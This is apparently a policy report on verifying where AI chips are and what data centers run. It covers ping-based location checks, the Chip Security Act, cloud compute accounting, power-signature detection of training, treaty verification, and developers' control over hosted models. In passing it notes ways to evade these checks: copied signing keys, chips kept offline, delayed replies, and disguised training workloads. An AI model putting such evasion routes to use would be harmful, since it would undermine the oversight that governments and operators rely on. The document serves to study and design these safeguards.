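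The same 15-millisecond reply doesn't strictly rule out all of China. The southern coast of China's Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so ruling it out would take a reply within about 13 milliseconds. In practice, signals in ordinary optical cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which cuts the maximum distance for a 15-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. But some links are faster, so a regulator who wants certainty has to use the vacuum speed and accept a looser limit.

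The regulator also needs to be careful when subtracting processing time. If it allows 5 milliseconds for signing, the 15-millisecond reply seems to put the chip within 1,500 km. But if the chip can sign in 1 millisecond, it could be up to 2,100 km away. The safe choice is to subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, or to subtract nothing.

A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Singapore behind a congested network, a security gateway or a cable that takes a long detour. The owner of a nearby chip can also delay the reply to make the chip look distant. The method's main strength is that the owner of a distant chip can't make the reply arrive early. An honest owner can therefore prove that a chip is close, provided the owner has a decent connection and there is a server near enough.

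It is easy to find a good place for the server if the chip is in Singapore, but harder if it is in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in under a millisecond to exclude China completely. The Center for AI Safety suggests checking that a chip stays within 50 miles (80 km) of where it belongs. That requires a reply in about half a millisecond if the regulator assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the server would have to be close to the data center and the chip would have to sign almost instantly. Checking that a chip is somewhere in Southeast Asia is much easier, but a server in Singapore could not easily detect that someone had moved a chip a few dozen kilometers across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia.

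The calculation gives the location of whatever holds the secret key. If someone copied the key out of the chip, a different machine in Singapore could answer while the chip was in Shenzhen. One possible second check is *GPU fingerprinting*, which looks for tiny differences in behavior that manufacturing leaves between chips, such as how long their parts take to do the same job. A matching fingerprint would not show where the chip is, but it would be evidence that the original chip was still answering. The differences between chips are slight, though, and a chip's behavior also changes with temperature, age and software.

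### Why CSET prefers pings to inspectors

CSET's researchers compared ping-based checks with the main alternatives. The descriptions below are simplified, and the last column gives one difficulty with each method.

| Method | How it checks a chip | A difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data center and examines the chips | Visits are expensive, and chips can leave after the inspector does |
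| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips in for examination | The chip has to stop working and travel, and may go somewhere else afterward |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | The inspector has to trust the video |
| Inventory management tools | Software reports which chips an operator has | The operator may control the software |
| GPS | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | Signals are weak indoors, and the inspector has to trust the receiver |
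| Network topology | Software infers the location from the networks a chip connects to | A network address can be misleading |
| Ping-based verification | A trusted server times a signed reply | A slow reply or silence is ambiguous |

CSET judges a method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise says only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods aren't secure enough against someone who wants to cheat, and some are also weak on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria, at least at first.

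Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data center has replaced 5 percent of its H100s with something else. A sample of 20 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one replacement (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance. But the inspector still has to travel to the site, get in and have servers taken out of service, and the result holds only for that day, whereas a server can ping the same chips every hour.

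The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That result is strong because it doesn't depend on one choice of assumptions. But the scenarios all share the same basic model, so their number is less impressive than it sounds. If smugglers found a cheap way around pings that the model didn't allow for, every scenario would be wrong in the same direction.

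Feldgoise says pings have "serious limitations" that make them less useful, but he expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Some smugglers would probably give up, though he thinks it is impossible to know how many. He also wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, which makes sense because a slow reply is weak evidence.

Chips that don't respond are a bigger problem than chips that respond slowly. A smuggler's customer can keep a chip offline and still use it. The exporter would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not whether it was in Shenzhen, in a warehouse or in a scrapyard. Some honest owners' chips wouldn't respond either. The disconnected clouds that security agencies use can't answer a server on the public internet, so those sites would need inspections or some other arrangement.

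Even so, the number of chips that stop responding can be informative. If 3 of a company's 2,000 chips stop, they have probably failed, but if 1,500 stop in the same week, the regulator should send somebody to visit.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. By July, supporters in the Senate planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to pass than it would be alone. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, the day of Huang's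 hearing (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The House's final version of the 2027 defense bill includes the act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on December 8 that the House could vote within days. As of December 9, the bill was not yet law. Nvidia helped get a different chip measure removed from the defense bill in 2025, but this time the committee leaders had already agreed to the package.

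The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of the duties, though Congress may have changed details since then. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026 with this timetable intact, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of the year.

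The June version would let companies use regular audits at the buyer's site instead of pings. An American company could also certify that all its chips are accounted for, if it can show that it controls their operation, repair and disposal. The American cloud company in the Lyon case could therefore vouch for its own chips in Frankfurt. This is a weaker check than a ping because the company is reporting on itself, but a company headquartered in the United States has a lot to lose by lying to the US government. Commerce could require stricter methods in some regions or from some companies.

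Commerce's rules could require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Without that time, ordinary faults among hundreds of thousands of chips could produce more reports than BIS's staff could read.

The version also limits what the act itself orders. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a *kill switch*, which would let someone turn the chip off remotely, or *geofencing*, which would stop it from working outside a permitted area. It also doesn't order location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it leaves out chips inside the United States. These limits are weaker than the prohibitions supporters sometimes describe. Under the text, nothing in the section should be read as telling Commerce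 to do these things, but Commerce keeps its other export control powers.

Without a kill switch, a smuggled chip that fails its check keeps working. Under the act, the seller or the buyer may face penalties or lose access to future chips, but a shell company that planned to make one purchase and disappear won't be deterred. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, plans a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. That would make smuggled chips much less valuable. It would also give whoever issues the licenses power over honest data centers, a kind of control that foreign buyers of American chips already worry about.

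The act would do little about chips already in China. Its main duty applies when a company exports or transfers a chip after the rules take effect, so it wouldn't put a location check on the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate. Smugglers wouldn't install the update voluntarily. Commerce would get the power to verify where previously exported chips are, but it would need somebody's cooperation to use it.

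### The industry's objections

Chip companies' first objection is that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says Nvidia told him something different in private. He said in November 2026 that company representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account deserves some caution.

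Nvidia's own products partly support him. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. It confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Then, two days before Huang's Senate hearing, the company announced that foreign *neoclouds*, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use the software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), it will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS.

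It is therefore hard to argue that locating a chip is infeasible, but that doesn't show a regulator can locate one whose owner is trying to deceive it. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence for customers who want to monitor their chips, whereas someone who buys smuggled chips wants to hide them. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls timing the most promising approach. A demonstration shows that the measurement works, but only a serious attempt to cheat, by people with money and access to the hardware, would show how well it resists deception. The association's word "untested" is fair if it refers to that resistance.

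The association's second objection is that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could make foreign buyers less willing to rely on American chips, according to a statement quoted in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. New software on every chip can contain new flaws, and a foreign ministry may not believe that an American location check does only what it is supposed to do. The June version requires Commerce to study whether later, stronger mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities. Distrust is harder to fix, because a buyer who distrusts the US government won't find a US government study reassuring. Publishing the software so that buyers can inspect it might help.

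Not every company agrees with the association. GeoComply signed a letter supporting the bill and called better location checks a straightforward win. The company sells technology for checking where internet users are, so it could expect some business from such checks.

Some critics fear surveillance and compare location verification to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware to which officials would have had the keys. The Center for AI Safety replies that data center operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about a data center's work than a chip's rough location does. It adds that companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The first reply is persuasive, but the second doesn't fit the June version well. That version would let Commerce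 keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The record needn't be a live feed, but it could still give the US government information about the hardware in a Malaysian data center.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) says that Congress has inhibited debate on the act by putting it in the defense bill. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long, and few members will vote against the whole military budget over chip tracking. However, the act had already been public for a year and a half and had passed a committee vote with no member opposed.

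### Who is behind a chip in the right place?

Even if the act passes and hourly pings confirm that a chip is in Singapore, they wouldn't show who controls it or what it is used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip there could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, which is less convincing, since detecting a move to China doesn't require following a chip from minute to minute.

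INF Tech, a Shanghai company, used chips in Indonesia that were, as far as anyone has reported, in the country where they were supposed to be. A location check would have confirmed this, and the company would have kept using them. The remote access rule of November 2026 addresses that situation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the defense bill would also make Commerce require a license for remote access.

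IAPS therefore treats checking the *end user* and checking the *end use* as separate jobs. Checking the user means finding out who has bought or rented the computing, mostly from company records and the data center's customer list. Commerce's proposed record would help, since it would name each chip's current user. But the user it names may be a cloud provider with hundreds of customers, some of whom rent a chip for only a few hours.

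Checking what a chip is used for is even harder than checking where it is, although the November rule's exemption for recommender systems depends on the chip's use. The signed reply from Singapore would be the same whether the chip was ranking videos or training a language model, because the chip signs a random number, which contains no information about its other work.

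## Can anyone tell what a data center is running, and stop it?

A timing check can confirm that a chip is in Frankfurt, but the company that operates the chip also knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses, and for how long. It can also end the job through its management software. The fifth meaning of "where", who holds the keys and the management software, therefore matters most here.

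### Cloud companies as go-betweens

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks against money laundering. A bank identifies its customers, keeps records, reports suspicious payments and can freeze an account. Companies that supply large amounts of computing would similarly secure models and data against theft, record who used how much computing, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by refusing or withdrawing service.

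Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a very large model. A developer that rents 30,000 chips would tell the cloud company what it plans to do with them. The cloud company would compare the stated plan with what the chips did and report any mismatch to the regulator. It could also refuse to supply the chips until the developer proved it had notified the government.

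The proposal is about companies that rent out chips and let customers run their own software on them. The cloud company in the Lyon case instead offers the model as a ready-made service, so it knows which model is answering, and the doctor's prompt passes through its own software. If the Irish firm rented bare servers and installed an open-weight model itself, the cloud company would normally know much less.

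| Information | Does the operator normally have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify some of it |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing |
| Power draw and network traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some operators collect it |
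| Code, training data, weights and prompts | No, because operators design their services to keep these private |
| Purpose of the work | Only if the customer declares it |

Heim and colleagues based this picture on providers' privacy policies and on six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024.

Billing records alone can settle some questions. Heim and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. If a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds, the most 16-bit arithmetic the chips could do is:

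10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Using 8-bit numbers would double this, but that would still not be enough to train a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. The customer could, however, have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The bill doesn't show whether the chips did one large job or a hundred small ones, and it leaves out any chips the customer rented elsewhere.

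Stopping a customer is easier than finding out what the customer is doing. Cloud companies already suspend accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. Blocking a single model is harder, because the operator of a bare server can't see which model the customer has loaded. The operator might have to suspend the Irish firm's whole account, which would take the assistant away from every hospital that uses it. Milder measures include slowing a job or withdrawing some of the chips during an investigation. A customer with a copy of the weights can start again elsewhere, so a shutdown has a lasting effect only if other providers refuse the customer too.

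### What happened to the customer identification rules?

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use large amounts of computing. Microsoft also discussed this measure that year. "Know your customer" is the banking term for verifying a client's identity. As Ansari describes the scheme, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

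In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, also called for reports when foreign customers trained very capable models.

The BIS export rule of November 2026 now serves part of the same purpose as the 2024 proposal, but it works through controls on exported chips instead of requirements for American cloud companies.

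The 2026 rule requires a Malaysian data center with American chips to check its large customers, which the 2024 proposal wouldn't have done. But the 2024 proposal would have required a provider in Virginia to identify a Chinese customer, and the 2026 rule doesn't clearly apply in that case. The 2024 proposal also covered foreign customers of every nationality.

Neither approach covers an American developer that rents chips from an American cloud company. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who use enough computing to train the most advanced models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the threat the government is worried about. Nationality matters a great deal if the worry is a rival army, but a model that could help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if its developer is American.

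### How training differs from inference on a power meter

Once a regulator knows who the customer is, it may want to know whether the customer is training a model or only running one. The two jobs use electricity differently. In a large training cluster, the chips repeatedly pause their calculations to exchange adjustments to the weights, so the power draw rises and falls about once a second. Running a model doesn't produce this steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive irregularly.

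The easiest evidence to collect comes from the chips' built-in sensors. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

The classifier caught about 99 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other jobs, but most of its alarms could still be false in practice because most jobs in a data center are legitimate. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training. The classifier would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 30 legitimate jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. At that rate, an alarm is a good reason to question the customer, but not to cut off their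 service.

Built-in sensors suit a cloud company monitoring its customers, since the customers don't control the software that collects the readings. A regulator monitoring the cloud company can't rely on them in the same way, because the company does control that software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested an external sensor instead, clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the weight update, which occurs because memory speed limits that step.

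Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that checks whether a chip's work looks like what the operator declared. The monitor learned from recordings of permitted work, here inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 stretches of training mixed in with inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the test covered only one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, monitors on 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to wait until many chips raised the alarm together.

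Kimpson's monitor also depends on good recordings. When the recordings left out idling, it sounded an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, which is annoying but which an inspector would notice. The monitor failed more seriously when Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that taught it what was normal but included it in those that set the alarm level. It then stayed silent through all 188 stretches. An inspector can catch this mistake by running some training openly and checking that the alarm sounds.

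A single meter on a building's electricity supply would be much simpler to install than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data and found that two readings a second would be enough to detect the rhythm of AI training. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute observation. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day unless the monitor combined several observations before sounding an alarm. Other computing with a similar rhythm also triggered the detector.

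Operators can try to disguise training from any of these methods, which makes detection less reliable but usually costs them speed or extra computing.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

These methods work best on traditional training, in which a model learns from existing text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model instead generates answers, and developers reward the better ones. Generating those answers is inference, even though it is part of training.

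Generating answers can take up most of the process. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating answers of up to 16,000 tokens took 84 percent of the time for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating answers of up to 16,000 tokens used as much as 70 percent of the computing resources.

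Developers also often generate these answers with the same software they use to serve customers, according to Gholipour et al. (2026) in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They may generate the answers and update the model's weights on different machines. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which a small group of servers updated the weights while a larger group generated answers. A power meter on the larger group would mostly record power used for inference.

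Under any law with a training threshold, a regulator that counted only weight updates could miss 70 percent of a reinforcement learning run, according to the figure in *SortedRL*. To count the generated answers too, it would need a way to separate those meant for training from those meant for users.

Network traffic might help an operator recognize reinforcement learning. Gholipour et al. point out that in reinforcement learning the developer hands out tasks in batches, often waits for the longest answer in each batch, and then changes the model's weights. An operator might therefore see many chips fall idle one after another and then receive new weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, that transfer is 200 gigabytes, while a typical prompt is a few kilobytes. Some newer systems don't wait for the longest answer, so the idle periods would be a less reliable sign than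 the transfers. The power studies mostly tested traditional training, and their success rates may not hold for reinforcement learning.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Power and traffic can suggest what kind of job is running, but they can't show which model it involves or whether the developer tested that model for safety. An operator could find out by reading the customer's code and data, which is exactly what most customers want to prevent. Confidential computing makes this harder still, since it hides the work from the operator. But it can also let an outsider check selected facts, through a process called *attestation*:

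1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, which will start only with firmware the manufacturer has signed.
2. When a job loads, protected hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the code. It can do the same for the weights.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprints, using a key that the outsider can trace back to the manufacturer.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of an approved version.

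The hospital in Lyon could refuse to send a patient's record until the machine in Frankfurt had passed this check. The record would then go only to the approved version of the assistant, and the cloud company couldn't read it. In the same way, a regulator could confirm, without receiving the model, that a developer had run a required safety test and got a certain result.

Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts for attestation, but Ansari judged in April 2026 that attestation for regulating AI still needed research and development. One reason was that the protected mode on AI chips didn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, according to a 2025 report Ansari cites. Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation, and newer chips may have overcome the limit. The limit matters a great deal for training, which can take thousands of chips, and less for a small model that fits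 on one.

Attestation covers only the machines that take part. If a developer proves that 1,000 chips are running an approved model, a regulator still doesn't know what the 9,000 chips in the next hall are running. The regulator also has to trust the manufacturer's key, which is easier for an American agency than for a Chinese one when the manufacturer is Nvidia. And a matching fingerprint shows only that the code is the approved code, so attestation can't catch a mistake in the approval.

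### When the developer owns the data center

The comparison with banks no longer holds if the developer owns the machines. Heim and colleagues still want their rules to apply, so that a company can't escape them by calling its computing "internal". An owner keeps useful records because it has to divide its chips among its teams. But the company that might have broken the rule would be keeping the records, checking them and deciding whether to shut itself down.

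Renting doesn't always solve this, because a cloud company that earns much of its income from one developer has a strong reason not to report it. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that several leading developers had close partnerships with particular cloud companies, such as OpenAI with Microsoft.

The problem is greatest with *internal deployment*, when a developer uses a model without releasing it, because no outside customer can notice that the model exists or complain about what it does. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of growing inference depend on whether developers use it mainly to serve outsiders or as part of training inside the company. A regulator would have trouble telling these uses apart by measuring power. Measuring the traffic leaving the building might help, because answers to customers go out over the internet. But answers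 for the company's engineers and answers for reinforcement learning can both stay inside, and to separate those, the regulator would probably need the developer's logs or employees willing to talk.

Some checks don't depend on an intermediary. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a regulator could attach its own meter to a data center's power supply and secure it against tampering. Rahman and Tajdari say their method could work on an owner's chips too, but only if special hardware prevented the owner from changing the readings. Inspectors could also visit and compare the records with the machines.

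To stop an owner, a government would have to go through the courts, send in the police or cut off the electricity. The second meaning of "where" matters again here because US authorities can enter a building in Virginia, and the owner can't quickly move it. Engineers have proposed remote off-switches inside the chips, but Ansari says these also need research and development.

### How rival governments could check a treaty

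An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would be harder to check than a domestic law. Each government might support the developers it was supposed to restrain, and neither would trust the other's cloud companies. Scher and Thiergart consider how the two sides could check each other all the same. Their proposals fit together roughly like this:

1. The countries register their AI chips and track new ones from the factory.
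2. They declare the data centers that hold the chips. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Timing checks could later replace some of the visits.
3. Each data center keeps a log of what its chips did and for how long.
4. Inspectors check the log. They might repeat parts of the declared jobs in a data center that both countries trust, or use signals such as power draw.
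5. They add up the chip-hours they couldn't verify. If these are too few for a forbidden training run, the data center passes.

The difficulty of the last step depends on the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the institute's proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare those above 10²². The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model.

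A data center with 10,000 H100 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the chips average 40 percent of their rated speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 3 percent of the total. To rule out a run that size, inspectors would have to verify about 97 percent of everything the data center did. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would take about 70 million chip-hours, more than three times what the data center could supply in that period, so inspectors would only have to count the chips.

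Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to avoid checking so many jobs. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry prompts and answers, but not the larger adjustments that chips exchange during training. A data center could then serve users without being able to carry out a large training run efficiently, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. However, developers are getting better at training models across many sites with slow connections, which makes this approach less reliable.

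Ansari rates 20 hardware measures on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings for the main steps of a treaty are uneven.

| Measure | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Inspecting data centers | Feasible now |
| Measuring a data center's power to detect large clusters | Feasible now |
| Classifying jobs | Feasible now with a cooperative operator, and soon with an uncooperative one |
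| Registering chips | Feasible soon |
| Checking location with software | Feasible soon |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Feasible soon with outside equipment, but speculative if built into the chips |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development |
| Proving how a model was trained, by saving its weights at intervals and repeating parts of the run | Needs research and development |
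| Requiring several governments' digital signatures to start a training run | Speculative |

The strictest measures are the least ready, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on people entering buildings, counting chips and reading meters. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of access can often make up for missing technology if governments are willing to grant it. That is a lot to ask, because it means letting a rival's inspectors into some of a country's most valuable industrial sites. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which require no new hardware.

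The ratings are Ansari's own judgments, based on published work. In April, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested the job classifiers against deliberate evasion or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Studies by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Kimpson and colleagues have since begun to do both, but most of that work used single chips, small groups of chips or simulations. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would want to see a test in a full-size data center.

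A treaty could also require countries to let each other test their models. Neither side would want to hand over its weights, or to reveal test questions that the other could prepare for. Confidential computing could address both concerns by running the tests on protected hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved. If the tested model's fingerprint matched that of the model in use, that would show they were the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and that the tests are still immature.

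### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers use cloud computing partly because providers promise not to look at their data. *Compute Monitoring*, an article on a Harvard law journal's website, warns that governments could make providers examine and disclose much more than usage records to find out what the computing is for. This worry is realistic because chip-hours don't reveal a customer's purpose, so a regulator who starts with them will often have a reason to ask for more.

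Heim and colleagues reply that the rules would cover only a few companies that use very large amounts of computing, and not individuals or small businesses. Providers would mostly use data they already collect for billing and maintenance, and would often keep it themselves unless a law or warrant required them to hand it over. GDPR also protects information about people more strictly than information about companies.

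The first of these replies depends on the threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the rules would affect a few wealthy developers. But the proposed treaty would require runs to be declared at 10²² FLOP, which a single server with eight H100s would reach in about 37 days. University laboratories would then have to explain their work to the authorities, which would break the promise to leave small users alone.

Developers worry that monitoring will reveal their trade secrets. A competitor could use even a record of chip-hours to tell when a developer had started training a new model. Detailed physical measurements can reveal far more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used them to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text.

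Their results suggest a partial remedy. They recorded the chip's current 10 million times a second, but accuracy hardly changed when they cut that rate by a factor of 256. The building's meter in Kimpson and colleagues' study would need only two readings a second. A regulator could therefore require the slowest meter that still detects training, which should leave much less for a competitor to learn. Readings that infrequent could not reveal the Lyon patient's record. A rule requiring the cloud company to find out what each prompt was for would be much harder to reconcile with a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

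## What control does a developer keep when its model runs on someone else's hardware?

The company that runs a data center can identify its customers and stop their work. A developer often has less power over how people use its model, because someone else runs the machine. It can set rules of use by contract wherever the model runs, but its ability to detect or respond to violations depends on two of the meanings of "where": the model's place in the network, and who holds the keys and management software.

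In February 2026 this issue became a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. OpenAI, a competitor, then accepted a contract it considered safer partly because its models would run only in the cloud.

### Seven ways to host a model

Suppose the US developer in the Lyon case forbids customers to use its model to calculate drug doses for children, and a doctor does it anyway. The developer's chance of finding out depends on how the hospital gets the model.

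Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard is stored in the weights, so it goes wherever the weights go. Developers also use *classifiers*, separate programs that score prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use and may block them. A classifier works only if somebody runs it between the user and the model, and its scores go to whoever controls the machine it runs on.

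The table shows how powers are usually divided. Court records about Claude document the main entries for the developer's own service and the disconnected classified network. The other entries follow from who administers the machines, and a contract can change some of them.

| Arrangement | Monitor use | Keep logs | Update safeguards | Cut off access | Protect the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
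| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace | Cloud company | Cloud company, and the customer if it wants | Cloud company for its own classifiers; developer by supplying a new version | Cloud company; developer by withdrawing the model | Cloud company |
| Dedicated or government cloud | Operator or customer; developer only if it runs a classifier and sees the results | Operator or customer | Whoever runs the classifiers | Operator | Operator |
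| Customer's own facility | Customer | Customer | Customer, using what the developer supplies | Customer; developer only through a license check | Customer, perhaps with hardware encryption |
| Disconnected classified network | Government and its contractors | Government and its contractors | Government, by approving a new version | Government | Government and its contractors |
| Device | Owner; developer if the device reports back | Owner | Developer, if the device goes online and accepts updates | Developer, if the device has to check in | Owner, until someone steals or captures the device |
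| Released weights | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Nobody, for all copies | Nobody |

A developer has the most control over its own service, even on rented servers, because it manages the software that handles each prompt. That software normally has to read the prompt, so the developer can log the question about the child's dose, run a classifier on it and close the user's account. The developer can also replace a weak classifier the same day without retraining the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards like these, which detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The weights stay on servers the developer manages, although a cloud company that owns the hardware has to help secure them.

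In a *cloud marketplace*, such as Amazon's Bedrock, customers rent many developers' models from one cloud company. The conference organizer AI Engineer notes that a private connection to a model doesn't put the model in the customer's own network, because AWS keeps that network separate from the Bedrock service account. The cloud company therefore holds the weights and handles the prompts. The developer would need the cloud company's help to cut off only the Lyon hospital, because withdrawing the model would cut off every other customer too.

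A *dedicated cloud* reserves machines for one customer or group, and a government cloud may also require staff with security clearances. The operator can still read logs and end jobs, as in an ordinary cloud. The developer's role depends on who runs the classifiers and who sees their results. In Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, a program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything.

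If the hospital runs the model in its basement, it controls the disk, the network cable and the power switch. The developer could supply software that stops working unless it regularly contacts a license server. But this wouldn't let the developer see the prompts, and a determined customer might disable the check. The hospital's chips have to be able to use the weights, so someone there could try to copy them. Confidential computing can make copying harder, but the hospital has the machine to itself and can keep trying for as long as it likes.

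On a disconnected or air-gapped network, the developer can't stop the model even with a license server. Government staff or contractors test each new version before installing it, and they can keep running the old one if they don't like the new one.

A phone or drone may go online often enough for the developer to update its model, but the owner can keep the device offline. Only smaller models fit on most devices. Anyone who captures a drone may recover the weights from it. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies and usually has no list of users. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The license may still forbid using the model to dose children, but the developer would probably learn of a violation only from a lawsuit or a newspaper.

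A developer's control over its model depends very little on physical distance. A developer in California can fully control a model it runs in Frankfurt, yet have no control over a copy in an air-gapped room across the street.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

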